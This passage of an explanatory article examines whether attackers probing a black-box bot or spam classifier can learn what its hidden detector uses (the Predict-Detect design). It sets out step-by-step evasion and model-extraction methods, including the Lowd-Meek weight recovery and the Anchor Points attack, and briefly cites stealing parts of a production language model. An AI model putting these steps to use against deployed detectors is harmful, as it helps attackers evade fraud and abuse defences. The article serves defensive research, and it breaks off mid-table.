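# Can attackers who probe a black-box classifier learn the importance of features its defender holds back?

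## The setting: a classifier that leaves some informative features out

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new inputs into classes. Spam filters, intrusion detectors and fraud checks sort inputs into legitimate and malicious ones. Attackers who want a malicious input to pass can send trial inputs, see which ones get through, and work out what to imitate. The study of this contest between attackers and defenders is called adversarial machine learning.

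Suppose a website has to tell human visitors from bots. When a visitor moves the pointer to a button and clicks, the site records mouse speed and click timing. Both are features (measurable properties of the input) that differ between humans and bots. The site uses only mouse speed to decide whether to admit the visitor. It feeds click timing only to a second model, whose output visitors never see. Can someone who writes bots learn that click timing matters by trying the page repeatedly?

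Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, describe a bot detector with these two features, but their classifier uses both. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, proposed the silent second model as part of a design called Predict-Detect. They claimed that no amount of probing would reveal how important the held-back features are. Whether they were right depends on what "important" means, what the attacker has besides the classifier's answers, and whether the second model stays silent once an attack begins.

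### Black-box access and probes

An outsider has black-box access to a deployed model when they can send it inputs and see its answers but cannot inspect its workings. A probe is an input that someone sends to learn from the answer. Probes arrive through the same channel as other inputs, so the defender cannot simply block them.

The bot detector returns only accept or reject, so each probe reveals little, but an attacker can learn more by combining many probes. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) describe a spammer who sends two emails that differ only in the word "Sale". If the filter blocks only the email with that word, the spammer learns that it affects the filter's decision and can disguise the word. Their bot-writer similarly guesses that click time counts, tries the range of human reaction times, and notes which values pass.

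Black-box attackers can have different amounts of access. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security survey), Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 attacks on image classifiers partly by how much the model returns: only a label, confidence scores for the top few classes, or scores for all of them. They also separated attackers who can adjust each probe to earlier answers from those who get no feedback. Rate limits, fees and the fear of raising suspicion usually limit the number of probes, but an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, locked inside an encrypted enclave, can query it without limit. In what follows, the attacker learns whether each probe is accepted or rejected and can adjust later probes in response. The claim about hidden importance is meant to hold however many probes they send.

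### The Predict-Detect design

The defender first ranks the features by importance, using labelled training data. Sethi and Kantardzic rank them by the F-value from analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the distance between the two classes' averages on a feature with the spread of that feature inside each class. A feature scores high if its values for humans overlap little with its values for bots.

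Next the defender assigns the ranked features alternately to two sets. In a worked example with five features, numbers 1, 3 and 5 go to one set and numbers 2 and 4 to the other. Both sets must predict well, and a random split, though simpler, could put most of the informative features in one set. Some data have a natural split. For example, a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint can give the face to one model and the fingerprint to the other.

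The defender trains the deployed classifier on the exposed features and a hidden detector on the hidden features. To train each model, the defender overwrites the other model's features with a constant such as zero or an empty string. Both models can then take the same complete input, and each ignores the features that were overwritten in its training. The word "hidden" is slightly misleading, because visitors still submit every feature and may well know that the site records them all. The design conceals only that the hidden features are informative.

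Once the system is running, only the deployed classifier's answer goes out. The defender compares the two models on every input, writing $d_t = 1$ if they disagree on input number $t$ and $d_t = 0$ if they agree, and keeps a running average that slowly forgets the past:

$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\, d_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Here $N$ sets the length of the memory. Cross-validation on the training data (training on nine tenths and measuring on the remaining tenth, repeated ten times) gives the normal rate of disagreement and its standard deviation. The defender suspects an attack when $D_t$ differs from the normal rate by more than $\theta$ standard deviations. Sethi and Kantardzic set $N$ to 500 and $\theta$ to 3 in their experiments with a single attack.

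Some invented numbers show the mechanism at work. Suppose 100 humans and 100 bots visit the site. Mouse speed looks human for 90 of the humans and 20 of the bots, and click timing happens to have the same rates. The two features overlap like this:

| | Both look human | Only mouse speed | Only click timing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Bots | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |

The deployed classifier admits everyone whose mouse speed looks human, and the hidden detector would admit everyone whose click timing looks human. They disagree on the two middle columns, which hold 50 of the 200 visitors, or 25%. The bot-writers then learn to fake mouse speed but leave click timing unchanged. All 100 bots get in, 80 of them with click timing that looks wrong, and disagreement rises to 98 out of 200, or 49%. If the normal rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points, the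 threshold is 31%, and the running average should cross it after about 145 visits, without the defender needing any labels.

The defender gets labels only after the alarm, when it collects the next batch of inputs and pays an expert to label them. If the deployed classifier's accuracy on that batch is well below its usual level, the defender treats the attack as confirmed and retrains both models on the new labels.

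### Why a defender would hold features back

Much of the advice in the field is to use as many informative features as possible in a security classifier, so that an attacker has to imitate all of them. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, accept that this delays the first successful attack, but object to its consequences after that attack.

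The paper reduces the problem to a toy case with two yes-or-no features, in which the legitimate example is (1, 1) and the malicious one is (0, 0). A classifier that requires both features to be 1 admits only (1, 1), so an attacker who gets in has exactly copied legitimate traffic. The recorded data no longer separates the two, so retraining is useless, and the defender has to invent new features and collect new data, which is slow and expensive. The paper calls this data nullification. A classifier that checks only the first feature also admits (1, 0). An attacker who uses (1, 0) gets in too, but the second feature still distinguishes the attack from legitimate traffic, and the defender can add that feature to a new classifier.

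The same reasoning extends to $N$ yes-or-no features, where the legitimate example has a one for every feature. If the classifier requires all $N$ ones, a random probe passes with probability $1/2^N$, and any probe that passes is a complete match. If the classifier checks only one feature, half of all random probes pass, but a passing probe is a complete match with probability only $1/2^{N-1}$. With ten features, the defender can choose to let in one random probe in 1,024, always a complete match, or one in two, of which one in 512 is a complete match.

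So the defender gives up some resistance to the first attack to remain able to detect attacks and repair the damage. Sethi and colleagues compare resistance to thicker vault walls and detection to a burglar alarm. The trade makes sense if a determined attacker will eventually get in, as they expect. The odds above also assume that the attacker fills in the unchecked features by coin toss.

### Three senses of importance

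A feature can be important in one sense and worthless in another. Three senses matter for held-back features.

The deployed classifier's reliance on a feature is how much its answer changes when that feature changes. Its reliance on every hidden feature is zero because the defender built it without those features.

The marginal relevance of feature $j$ is how well it predicts the true class on its own. It equals $A(\{j\}) - A(\varnothing)$, where $A(S)$ is the best accuracy anyone could reach from a set of features $S$, and $A(\varnothing)$ is the best accuracy without any features.

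Added relevance is how much the feature improves prediction once the exposed features $E$ are known: $A(E \cup \{j\}) - A(E)$.

Accuracy is easy to calculate, but it can miss informative features, because a feature can change the probability of a class without ever changing the best guess. A more general test is whether the feature carries any information about the class, either alone or given the exposed features.

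The invented visitors from above show how the three senses differ. Suppose the site also records crossing time, the time the pointer takes to cover a fixed distance to the button. Crossing time is that distance divided by the average mouse speed, so it carries the same information as mouse speed. The deployed classifier still uses only mouse speed.

| Feature | Reliance | Marginal relevance | Added relevance |
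|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse speed | full: it alone settles the answer | 35 points (85% against 50%) | none: already in use |
| Click timing | zero | 35 points (85% against 50%) | 3.5 points (88.5% against 85%) |
| Crossing time | zero | 35 points (85% against 50%) | zero |

The 88.5% accuracy comes from admitting only visitors who look human on both mouse speed and click timing, which classifies 81 humans and 96 bots correctly. Each of the three features predicts equally well alone, but only adding click timing would improve the deployed classifier. A probe that changes only click timing or only the recorded crossing time never changes the classifier's answer.

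*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that a feature can have marginal relevance without added relevance, and the reverse. Its example of the first case is a redundant copy, and crossing time is one. Its example of the second uses two independent fair coin flips and a class that is 1 when exactly one coin lands heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the class, but together they determine it. The guide also points out that a standard test of importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the model's predictions become, gives zero for any feature the model does not rely on, however informative that feature is.

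In *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring feature importance, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish how a fitted model uses a feature from how the feature relates to the target in the process that generated the data. Reliance concerns the model's use of a feature, while both kinds of relevance concern the data-generating process, since humans and bots click differently whether or not any classifier uses the difference. The ranking step in Predict-Detect scores each feature separately with ANOVA, so the defender splits the features into two sets using a rough measure of marginal relevance.

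### What an attacker may have

"Black-box" describes the attacker's access to the model but doesn't specify what else they know. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers, therefore puts knowledge of the model and knowledge of data on separate scales. The possibilities for held-back features are listed below, roughly from least to most knowledge.

1. Answers only. The attacker sends probes and reads accept or reject. Even this attacker knows something, as *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, points out. They know what task the classifier performs, and they need a rough idea of what kind of features it uses. Adding code that never runs to a piece of malware will teach them nothing about a detector that watches programs run.

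2. The list of recorded features. The attacker knows how many features there are, of what type and in what range. In 2017 Sethi and Kantardzic granted their attacker this much, on the ground that publications about similar systems or educated guessing could supply it.

3. Natural inputs. These are real examples from the population that the classifier serves, with realistic values in every feature, hidden ones included. For the bot detector they might be logs from a comparable site, with humans and bots mixed together and nobody saying which is which. Made-up inputs with random click timings do not count, because they lose the combinations of values that real visitors produce. Suya and colleagues rate the quality of such data separately from its quantity.

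4. Inputs with true labels. The attacker also knows which class each example belongs to. Small amounts can be easy to come by: a spammer's personal inbox contains legitimate email, and a bot-writer knows which visits came from their own bots.

5. The defender's procedure. The attacker knows that the defender ranks features by F-value, deals them alternately and runs a hidden detector, though not necessarily which feature went where. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of thumb from nineteenth-century cryptography, tells designers to assume that the adversary knows the system. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that Predict-Detect respects it, since the attacker may know which features exist and is misled only about their importance. Read strictly, the principle would seem to hand the attacker the procedure as well.

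Attackers can acquire these in any order. Someone could read about Predict-Detect without having any labelled examples. The attacker Sethi and Kantardzic considered in 2018 has the classifier's answers and the list of features, but not the defender's training data.

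## The case that probing reveals nothing about unused features

### The claim and its two-bit example

Sethi and colleagues make two claims about an attacker who probes a classifier trained without certain features. The stronger claim is that the attacker is "made to believe that they are not important", and so ends up with a false belief. The weaker claim is that no amount of probing will show the attacker how important those features are.

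Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with the same toy data as before, in which the legitimate example is (1, 1) and the malicious one is (0, 0). Call the two features $X_1$ and $X_2$. Several rules separate the two examples perfectly, and an attacker needs only four probes to see everything a rule does:

| Probe $(X_1, X_2)$ | Accept if both are 1 | Accept if either is 1 | Accept if $X_1$ is 1 |
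|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | reject | reject | reject |
| (0, 1) | reject | accept | reject |
| (1, 0) | reject | accept | accept |
| (1, 1) | accept | accept | accept |

If the rule uses both features, the attacker can see that both matter. If it uses only $X_1$, the attacker learns that $X_1$ has to be 1, but the answers don't show whether legitimate users send (1, 0) or (1, 1).

Legitimate examples might instead all be (1, 0) and malicious ones (0, 1), which would make $X_2$ just as informative but in the opposite direction. Or $X_2$ might be equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both classes, which would make it uninformative. A defender who keeps $X_2$ out of the classifier would deploy the same rule in all three cases, so the attacker would see the same four answers.

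In the original example $X_2$ has full marginal relevance but no added relevance, because $X_1$ already settles the class.

### What probing recovers about features in use

Probing works very well on features that a classifier does use. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and reject the input if the total exceeds a threshold. Many spam filters work this way. The attacker in their model knows the features, can send any combination of values, and starts with one input that the classifier rejects and one that it accepts. If the features are continuous quantities such as mouse speed, the attack goes like this:

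1. Take the rejected input and change its features one at a time to the accepted input's values. At some point the answer flips, and the feature that the attacker has just changed must have a non-zero weight. Call it the reference feature.
2. Adjust the reference feature, halving the range of possible values with each probe, until the input lies almost exactly on the boundary between accept and reject.
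3. Move the reference feature one unit into the accepted side.
4. From there, move each other feature until the answer flips. A feature that has to move four units has a quarter of the reference feature's weight.
5. If even a very large move in either direction never flips the answer, record a weight of zero.

The attacker learns only the ratios between weights, but these are enough because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any classification. Lowd and Meek proved that the attack finds every weight to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. The number of probes per feature grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so halving the error takes roughly one more probe per feature.

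Yes-or-no features are harder for the attacker, who can't move a feature further to make up for a small weight. Lowd and Meek showed that the attacker can still get past the filter with few changes, without learning all the weights. They trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 yes-or-no features, and simulated a spammer trying to get a message through with as few word changes as possible. With a list of the 1,000 most common words, the median run took about 25,000 probes against one filter and 10,000 against the other. More than half the time, the spammer came within 17% of the smallest possible number of changes. These figures exclude runs in which the spammer never found a first word that flipped the answer (16% of runs against one type of filter and 28% against the other).

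In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) extended the theory well beyond linear rules. They proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled examples, an attacker can efficiently learn the deployed classifier from its answers. The attacker runs the same kind of learning algorithm, using the answers as labels. This is in one respect easier than the defender's task, because some classifier of the right type fits the answers perfectly, while there may be none that fits the true classes.

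Ito, Miura and Todo have since extracted neural networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). The networks were small, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and were trained to classify images of digits and clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of random inputs. The attack assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, and it took about 5 billion probes for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The same researchers had pointed out in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that some neurons are almost always active, and that finding the point where one switches off gets exponentially harder in deeper networks. They proposed a workaround that infers such a neuron's parameters from the next layer.

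All these attacks aim at the deployed classifier. A perfect copy of the bot detector would ignore click timing, just as the original does.

### A proof that the answers cannot go beyond the rule

Sethi and Kantardzic argue from their example, but the modest version of their claim has a short general proof. Let a "world" specify how often each combination of exposed features, hidden features and true class occurs, and which rule the defender deploys. Take any two worlds that share a rule $f$ depending only on the exposed features. They may differ in every other way. For example, click timing might separate humans from bots almost perfectly in one world and be worthless in the other.

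The attacker chooses the first probe before seeing any answers, so it is the same in both worlds. The answer is $f$ applied to the probe's exposed features, so it is also the same. The attacker chooses each later probe based on the earlier probes and answers, so that probe and its answer are the same too. If the attacker picks probes at random, this argument applies to each possible run of random choices, so the full record of probes and answers is equally likely in both worlds.

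To see what this means for the attacker's beliefs, let $J$ be the importance of the hidden features, $R$ the deployed rule and $T$ the record of probes and answers. Then

$$P(J \mid T) = \sum_r P(J \mid R=r)\,P(R=r \mid T).$$

Probing changes only $P(R=r \mid T)$, the attacker's beliefs about which rule the defender has deployed. Once the attacker knows the rule, further probes do not change the remaining uncertainty, $P(J \mid R=r)$.

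*Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) proves a general result of this kind for any secret and any set of queries, even when the answers are noisy. If two secrets give the same probabilities of answers to each individual query, no adaptive strategy can tell them apart. An attacker can learn at most which group of indistinguishable secrets contains the true one.

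They give the example of an attacker who has a hospital table of ten anonymous records and wants to know which is John Doe's. The attacker can ask for his postcode, age and discharge date. Two records have the same postcode, age and discharge date, but one lists heart disease and the other flu. If one of these is John Doe's, those questions can't reveal which illness he has. Similarly, if the defender would deploy the same classifier whether a held-back feature was important or not, probing that classifier can't reveal the feature's importance.

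Learning the rule can still change what the attacker thinks about hidden features, because $P(J \mid R)$ depends on how the attacker expects defenders to behave. For example, a bot-writer who starts out 60% sure (an invented figure) that click timing is informative may revise that estimate after finding that the classifier doesn't use it.

| What the bot-writer assumes about the defender | Belief that click timing is informative, after finding it unused |
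|---|---|
| Uses all informative features and no others | 0% |
| Holds back 30% of informative features and never uses uninformative ones | 31% |
| Leaves out half of all features, whether informative or not | 60% |

Only a bot-writer who makes the assumption in the top row becomes certain of something false. So the claim that attackers are "made to believe" the hidden features are unimportant is true only if attackers don't suspect that defenders hold features back. The modest claim doesn't depend on what attackers suspect. A million more probes wouldn't change the percentage in any row.

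### How much information the answers can carry

The number of probes also limits what an attacker can learn about anything, including the features in use. If each answer has $k$ possible values, then $q$ answers have at most $k^q$ possible combinations, so they carry at most $q \log_2 k$ bits of information. An accept-or-reject answer carries at most one bit, so twenty of them can distinguish at most about a million possibilities. To learn ten independent weights to ten bits of precision each, an attacker needs at least 100 such answers, however the probes are chosen. The halving step in Lowd and Meek's attack comes close to this limit because each probe rules out half of the remaining range.

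*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models that companies offer online. The attacker wants the scores that a model assigns to possible next words. The minimum number of queries is the total information in the scores divided by the information in each answer. The best attack needed only about one more query per score than that minimum.

Attackers can learn more when the classifier gives more detailed answers. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) considers a service that explains its decisions by giving the smallest change to an input that would reverse the outcome. A rejected loan applicant might be told how much more income they would have needed. If the service measures change by ordinary straight-line distance, one such explanation reveals an entire linear classifier.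 The shortest line from the input to the boundary meets it at a right angle, so the line's direction gives the ratios between the weights, and the point where they meet gives the threshold. With some other measures of distance, the attacker may need one explanation per feature plus one more.

Even these explanations wouldn't help with hidden features. The shortest line to the boundary never involves changing a feature whose weight is zero. In general, if $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits that $X$ reveals about $Y$, the proof and the limit together give

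$$I(J;T) \le \min\{\,I(J;R),\; q\log_2 k\,\}.$$

More probes and richer answers about the deployed rule increase $q\log_2 k$ but not $I(J;R)$. If the rule is statistically independent of how important the hidden features are, $I(J;R)$ is zero and the attacker can learn nothing about their importance by probing.

### Testing whether a feature is in use

An attacker can find out that a feature is unused or nearly unused. To test click timing, a bot-writer sends pairs of inputs that are identical except for click timing. If a non-random classifier ever gives different answers to the two inputs in a pair, it uses click timing.

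Suppose that changing click timing would flip a fraction $p$ of answers. The chance that $n$ independent pairs all fail to show it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

For $p$ = 1%, that comes to 299 pairs. If the bot-writer sends that many and sees no flips, they can be 95% confident that changing click timing flips fewer than 1% of answers. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 pairs.

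An attacker testing many features can save probes by comparing each unchanged input with a separate altered copy for each feature. Twenty features at 300 pairs each then take 300 × 21 = 6,300 probes. Running twenty tests raises the chance that at least one will miss something, so to keep that overall risk at 5%, the attacker needs about 600 pairs per feature, or 12,600 probes.

The percentages apply only to the kind of inputs the attacker sends. If the classifier would firmly reject all of them because of mouse speed, changing another feature won't flip any answers even if the classifier uses it. It is better to test inputs near the boundary, but these can be hard to find. Suppose a filter has four yes-or-no features with weights 3, 5, 9 and 0.5, and rejects an input if the total exceeds 8. The feature with weight 0.5 makes a difference only when the other three add up to exactly 8, which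 happens in just one of their eight combinations. With hundreds of features, such a combination can be very hard to find. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a yes-or-no feature ever affects a linear classifier's answer is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. An attacker who has shown that a feature rarely matters therefore can't always show that it never does.

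The test also doesn't show why a feature is unused. Suppose the site records the last digit of each visitor's arrival time, which has nothing to do with whether the visitor is human. Neither this digit nor click timing would produce a flip in 300 pairs, even though the defender left out the digit because it is useless and click timing because it is useful.

### What the proof assumes

The proof requires that attackers see only the deployed classifier's answers. If the site asked visitors to solve a puzzle whenever the hidden detector disagreed with the classifier, anyone could probe the hidden detector too. Retraining after an alarm causes a similar problem, because the new classifier may use features that the old one didn't. The deployed classifier therefore has to stay fixed, just as Boreale and Pampaloni's result requires that answers don't depend on earlier queries.

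The argument also assumes that the attacker has no outside data. Someone with natural inputs could check whether click timing varies with the classifier's answers, which made-up inputs can't show. General knowledge can help too. An attacker who discovers that the classifier uses mouse speed, and knows that crossing time is distance divided by speed, can work out that crossing time has marginal relevance. This conclusion combines the classifier's rule with a fact about the world, which helps determine $P(J \mid R)$.

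Probing leaves the attacker's beliefs about the hidden features' importance unchanged only if the defender's choice of which features to hide is unrelated to that importance. Predict-Detect doesn't strictly satisfy this condition, because the defender chooses the hidden features by alternating down a ranked list, and an attacker who knows this can infer something about their importance.

This argument limits only what probing adds to an attacker's existing beliefs. A bot-writer may already suspect that people and programs time their clicks differently. Probing won't confirm that suspicion, but it won't give them a good reason to drop it unless they believe the defender would have used click timing if it were informative.

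### Does the design rely on secrecy?

The most obvious objection comes from Kerckhoffs's principle that defenders should assume the adversary knows the system. If hiding features works only while attackers are unaware that defenders do it, it fails against any attacker who has read about Predict-Detect.

Sethi and colleagues use this strong form of the principle to argue against other defences that rely on disinformation. For their own design, they use a milder form, that security should not rely solely on the attacker's lack of information. Like Sethi and Kantardzic, they reply that the design misleads the attacker only about the importance of features.

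That reply is weak if the attacker knows how the defender split the features. Paired probes already reveal most of the split, since they show which recorded features the classifier ignores. If the attacker also knows that a hidden detector uses $X_2$, and that the defender chose the detector's features because they were informative, the attacker is no longer misled about the importance of $X_2$.

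But the attacker still doesn't know what value of $X_2$ to send. Legitimate examples might be (1, 1) or (1, 0). The defender could deploy the same rule and choose the same split in either case, so the proof still applies, now with the legitimate value of $X_2$ as the secret. For example, a bot-writer who knows that the detector uses click timing still has to find out how humans time their clicks.

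There is a better reply than the one Sethi and colleagues give. Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to depend on a secret key, and here the behaviour of legitimate users on the hidden features can serve as that key. It is a poor key, though, because a website's defender doesn't choose how people click and can't change it if it leaks, whereas a cryptographer can pick a key at random and replace it. Anyone who can record real visitors can also study how they behave.

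## What the experiments on held-back features showed

Two studies from 2018 tested held-back features by simulation. In both, a program acting as the attacker probes the deployed classifier, generates attack samples from the accepted probes, and sends them in bulk. The experiments measure how often these samples get past models that use features the attacker couldn't probe, not what the attacker infers about those features.

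### The simulated attacker

Both studies use the Anchor Points attack, which Sethi and Kantardzic introduced in 2017 for an attacker who has only the list of features and the classifier's answers. With every feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, the attack has three steps:

1. Send random points until the classifier accepts one. This is the seed.
2. Pick an accepted point at random, add noise to the whole of it, and send the result. If the classifier accepts it, keep it as an anchor point. Do this 1,000 times, with more noise when the classifier has accepted a larger share of the probes so far.
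3. Pick two anchor points, add a little noise to each, and take a random point on the line between them. Do this 2,000 times to make the attack samples.

Against linear classifiers on ten datasets, the average evasion rate was 97.7%. Against Google's cloud prediction service, whose workings were secret, it was at least 99% on three security datasets. The lowest rate was 8%, against a decision tree for spam. *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) notes the low rates against decision trees and leaves the cause for further work. The longer 2017 paper suggests that the spam tree relies on a few key features, which random noise mostly misses.

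The seed matters for hidden features because it sets their starting values. The 2017 paper mentions that a spammer could start from an email in their own inbox, but in its experiments every seed is a random point. The first 2018 study kept the attack's settings unchanged, and neither 2018 study describes another source of seeds. The hidden features of each attack sample therefore start at random values and change at random as the attacker adds noise, and the classifier's answers can't move them towards the values of real users.

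In the 2018 studies, the researchers added a step before the attacker makes attack samples. The attacker trains 50 linear models on the probes and the classifier's responses, each using a random half of the features, and keeps only the probes on which at least 45 models agree. Suppose a classifier accepts anything with a high value on either of two features. The basic attack would produce many samples high on only one, while the filtered attack keeps those high on both, which look more like legitimate inputs.

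### What happened when the classifier used every feature

Sethi and colleagues first ran these attacks on classifiers with no held-back features. They used five small datasets: 500 synthetic points, 1,886 recordings of mouse movements by humans and bots, 11,055 web pages (some of them phishing pages), and two sets of about 1,500 handwritten digits. Each digit set contained two different digits, one of which stood in for the malicious class. They averaged all results over 30 runs.

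To judge whether a defender could notice an attack, they trained 50 linear models on the original training data, again giving each a random half of the features. A sample counts as uncertain if between 13 and 37 of the 50 models classify it as legitimate. The adversarial margin density is the share of successful attack samples that are uncertain. A high value means that many of these samples look legitimate on some features and malicious on others, so a defender could spot them without labels.

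When the deployed classifier was an ensemble using all the features, an average of 50% of the basic attack's samples were uncertain. Filtering cut this to 12%, and the evasion rate rose slightly, to 99.9%. On the mouse data, 0.2% of the filtered attack samples were uncertain.

Other defences also had weaknesses. Adding randomness to the answers lowered the evasion rate by 22.9% on average, but an attacker who sent each probe five times and trusted only unanimous answers recovered most of that loss. A restrictive classifier, which accepts only inputs close to the legitimate training data, left no uncertain attack samples, as expected from the argument about data nullification.

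The restrictive classifier cut the evasion rate from 99% to 4% on the ten-feature synthetic data, so a defender who mainly wants to keep attackers out might well prefer it, although Sethi and colleagues count it as a failure. The case for it is much weaker on the mouse data, where the evasion rate fell only from 99% to 88%.

### Hiding half the features

In the main experiment, Sethi and colleagues removed a random half of the features from the deployed classifier and ran the filtered attack again. They also trained a separate model on the removed features and checked how many attack samples it accepted. The deployed classifier accepted about 99% of the attack samples on every dataset.

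| Dataset | Features | Accuracy: all features, then half | Uncertain share: all features, then half | Evasion rate against the hidden-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10 | 100%, 100% | 0.01, 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Mouse movements | 26 | 100%, 100% | 0.002, 0.075 | 0.65 |
| Phishing pages | 46 | 93.1%, 89.4% | 0.19, 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 16 | 97.1%, 95.1% | 0.22, 0.65 | 0.32 |
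| Digits 1 and 7 | 16 | 99.5%, 94.9% | 0.16, 0.52 | 0.32 |

Hiding half the features raised the uncertain share on every dataset, by 0.28 on average. Accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, so the hidden features had little added relevance for these models. They had none in the synthetic data, where the averages of the two classes are ten standard deviations apart on every feature and any single feature separates the classes almost perfectly.

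The share of attack samples marked uncertain can understate how many a defender would notice. On the mouse data, the hidden-feature model rejected 35% of the attack samples, but only 7.5% were uncertain. The models that define uncertainty each mix exposed and hidden features, so exposed features that the attacker has imitated well can outweigh suspicious hidden ones. A detector that uses only hidden features avoids this problem.

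### Why the hidden-feature model still accepted many attacks

Even if attackers learn nothing about the hidden features, some of their samples will pass a model based on them, because a model that divides all possible inputs into two classes will accept some random ones. This can help explain why two thirds of the attackers' samples pass. In the synthetic data, legitimate values centre on 0.75 and malicious values on 0.25, so the dividing line should fall near 0.5. An attacker who picked values for the hidden features uniformly at random between 0 and 1 would then pass about half the time.

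The observed rate of 0.67 is higher than that, but it isn't evidence that the attacker learned anything. If legitimate and malicious inputs swapped their values on the hidden features and nothing else changed, the defender would deploy the same classifier and the attacker would generate the same attack samples. But the hidden-feature model would reject what it used to accept, so its evasion rate would be 0.33. By the same reasoning, the rates of 0.32 for the digits would become 0.68.

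Chance may explain part of the gap. All the attack samples in a run descend from a single random seed, so their hidden values are related. In the extreme case, where a run's samples either all pass the hidden-feature model or all fail it, an average over 30 runs would have a standard error of about nine percentage points. The result for the synthetic data would then be a little under two standard errors above one half. Sethi and colleagues don't report how much these rates varied between runs.

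The study also did not measure how often each hidden-feature model accepts random points that have not been through an attack. Without that baseline, it is impossible to tell whether 0.32 is unusually low or simply reflects a model that classifies most random inputs as malicious.

Sethi and colleagues call the hidden features "relatively unattacked" information that the defender can use for retraining. This description is reasonable for the digits, where about two thirds of the attack samples still looked malicious, but less convincing for the synthetic and mouse data, where about two thirds looked legitimate. The first study didn't test retraining.

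### Detecting attacks on a stream of inputs

Sethi and Kantardzic did test it in the second study, using the full Predict-Detect design with its disagreement alarm. They built streams of 20,000 inputs from four of the five datasets, leaving out the one of digits 1 and 7. Half of the inputs were legitimate. After 1,000 inputs, the attacker started mixing in probes at a rate of 5% to avoid setting off the alarm. After 10,000 inputs, attack samples replaced all the malicious ones.

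The experiments compared Predict-Detect with three alternatives: never retraining, retraining with every input's true label available immediately, and monitoring a classifier that uses every feature for a rise in uncertain inputs. The table gives accuracy over the whole stream. The Predict-Detect figures are for a defender who keeps the same features hidden after retraining.

| Stream | Never retrain | All labels available | Watch uncertain inputs | Predict-Detect | Inputs labelled for Predict-Detect |
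|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2% | 95.7% | 74.2% | 85.4% | 5% |
| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 97.7% | 73.9% | 97.4% | 2.5% |
| Phishing pages | 68.9% | 93.8% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Digits 0 and 8 | 71.9% | 95.6% | 71.7% | 91.8% | 2.5% |

The first column shows how completely the attacks evaded the classifier. A classifier whose only errors were accepting every attack sample would get 75% of the stream right, because attacks start halfway through and make up half of the samples from then on. Watching for uncertain inputs worked no better than doing nothing, because the attacker had filtered them out.

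Predict-Detect detected the attack on all four streams. Each alarm requires 500 labels, or 2.5% of the stream, so the higher figures for the synthetic and phishing data reflect false alarms. Sethi and Kantardzic also ran streams of 100,000 inputs with five successive attacks. Predict-Detect raised between five and seven alarms per stream, and its accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, compared with 95% to 98% when every label was available.

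A hidden detector can accept most attack samples and still reveal an attack through its disagreements with the other model. If the acceptance rate of 0.65 from the first study carries over to the mouse data, the two models would disagree on about a third of the attack samples. Attack samples make up half of the traffic, so the models would disagree on about 17% of all inputs. In normal conditions, two models that are each 99.8% accurate can disagree on at most 0.4% of inputs.

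This signal shrinks with the attacker's share of the traffic. If attacks were 5% of inputs instead of half, the same disagreement would amount to less than 2% of traffic. Sethi and Kantardzic tested such unbalanced streams separately and lowered the alarm threshold from 3 standard deviations to 1.5 to allow for the imbalance.

Disagreement between the models also helped the defender choose which inputs to label after an alarm. In one test on synthetic data, 5% of the traffic was malicious and the defender could label only 25 of the 500 inputs collected. The defender got about one malicious example by choosing at random, and about 12 by taking up to half of the 25 from inputs on which the models disagreed. The F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged inputs that are malicious, rose from 0.66 to 0.84.

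### How many features to hide, and whether data can spare them

A defender might prefer to hide only a few features and use the rest for prediction. Sethi and Kantardzic compared hiding 10%, 25% and 50% of the important features. On the synthetic stream, again with the same features hidden throughout, accuracy was 96% with 10% hidden, 91% with 25% and 88% with 50%. On the other three streams, it varied by at most two percentage points.

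With 25% or 50% of the features hidden, the defender got exactly one alarm on every stream, the correct number for one attack. With 10% hidden, there were two alarms on the phishing stream and three on the digits stream. The digits data has only 16 features, so hiding 10% means hiding one or two, which probably makes the detector erratic. Sethi and Kantardzic recommend hiding between 25% and 50%.

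The experiments used five security datasets to test whether real data can supply two good models. The features in each dataset were ranked by importance and dealt into two or more separate sets. A linear model was trained on each set, and the accuracy of the worst model was recorded.

| Dataset | Features | One model with all features | Worst of two sets | Worst of three sets | Most sets within 10% of full accuracy |
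|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movements | 26 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 9 |
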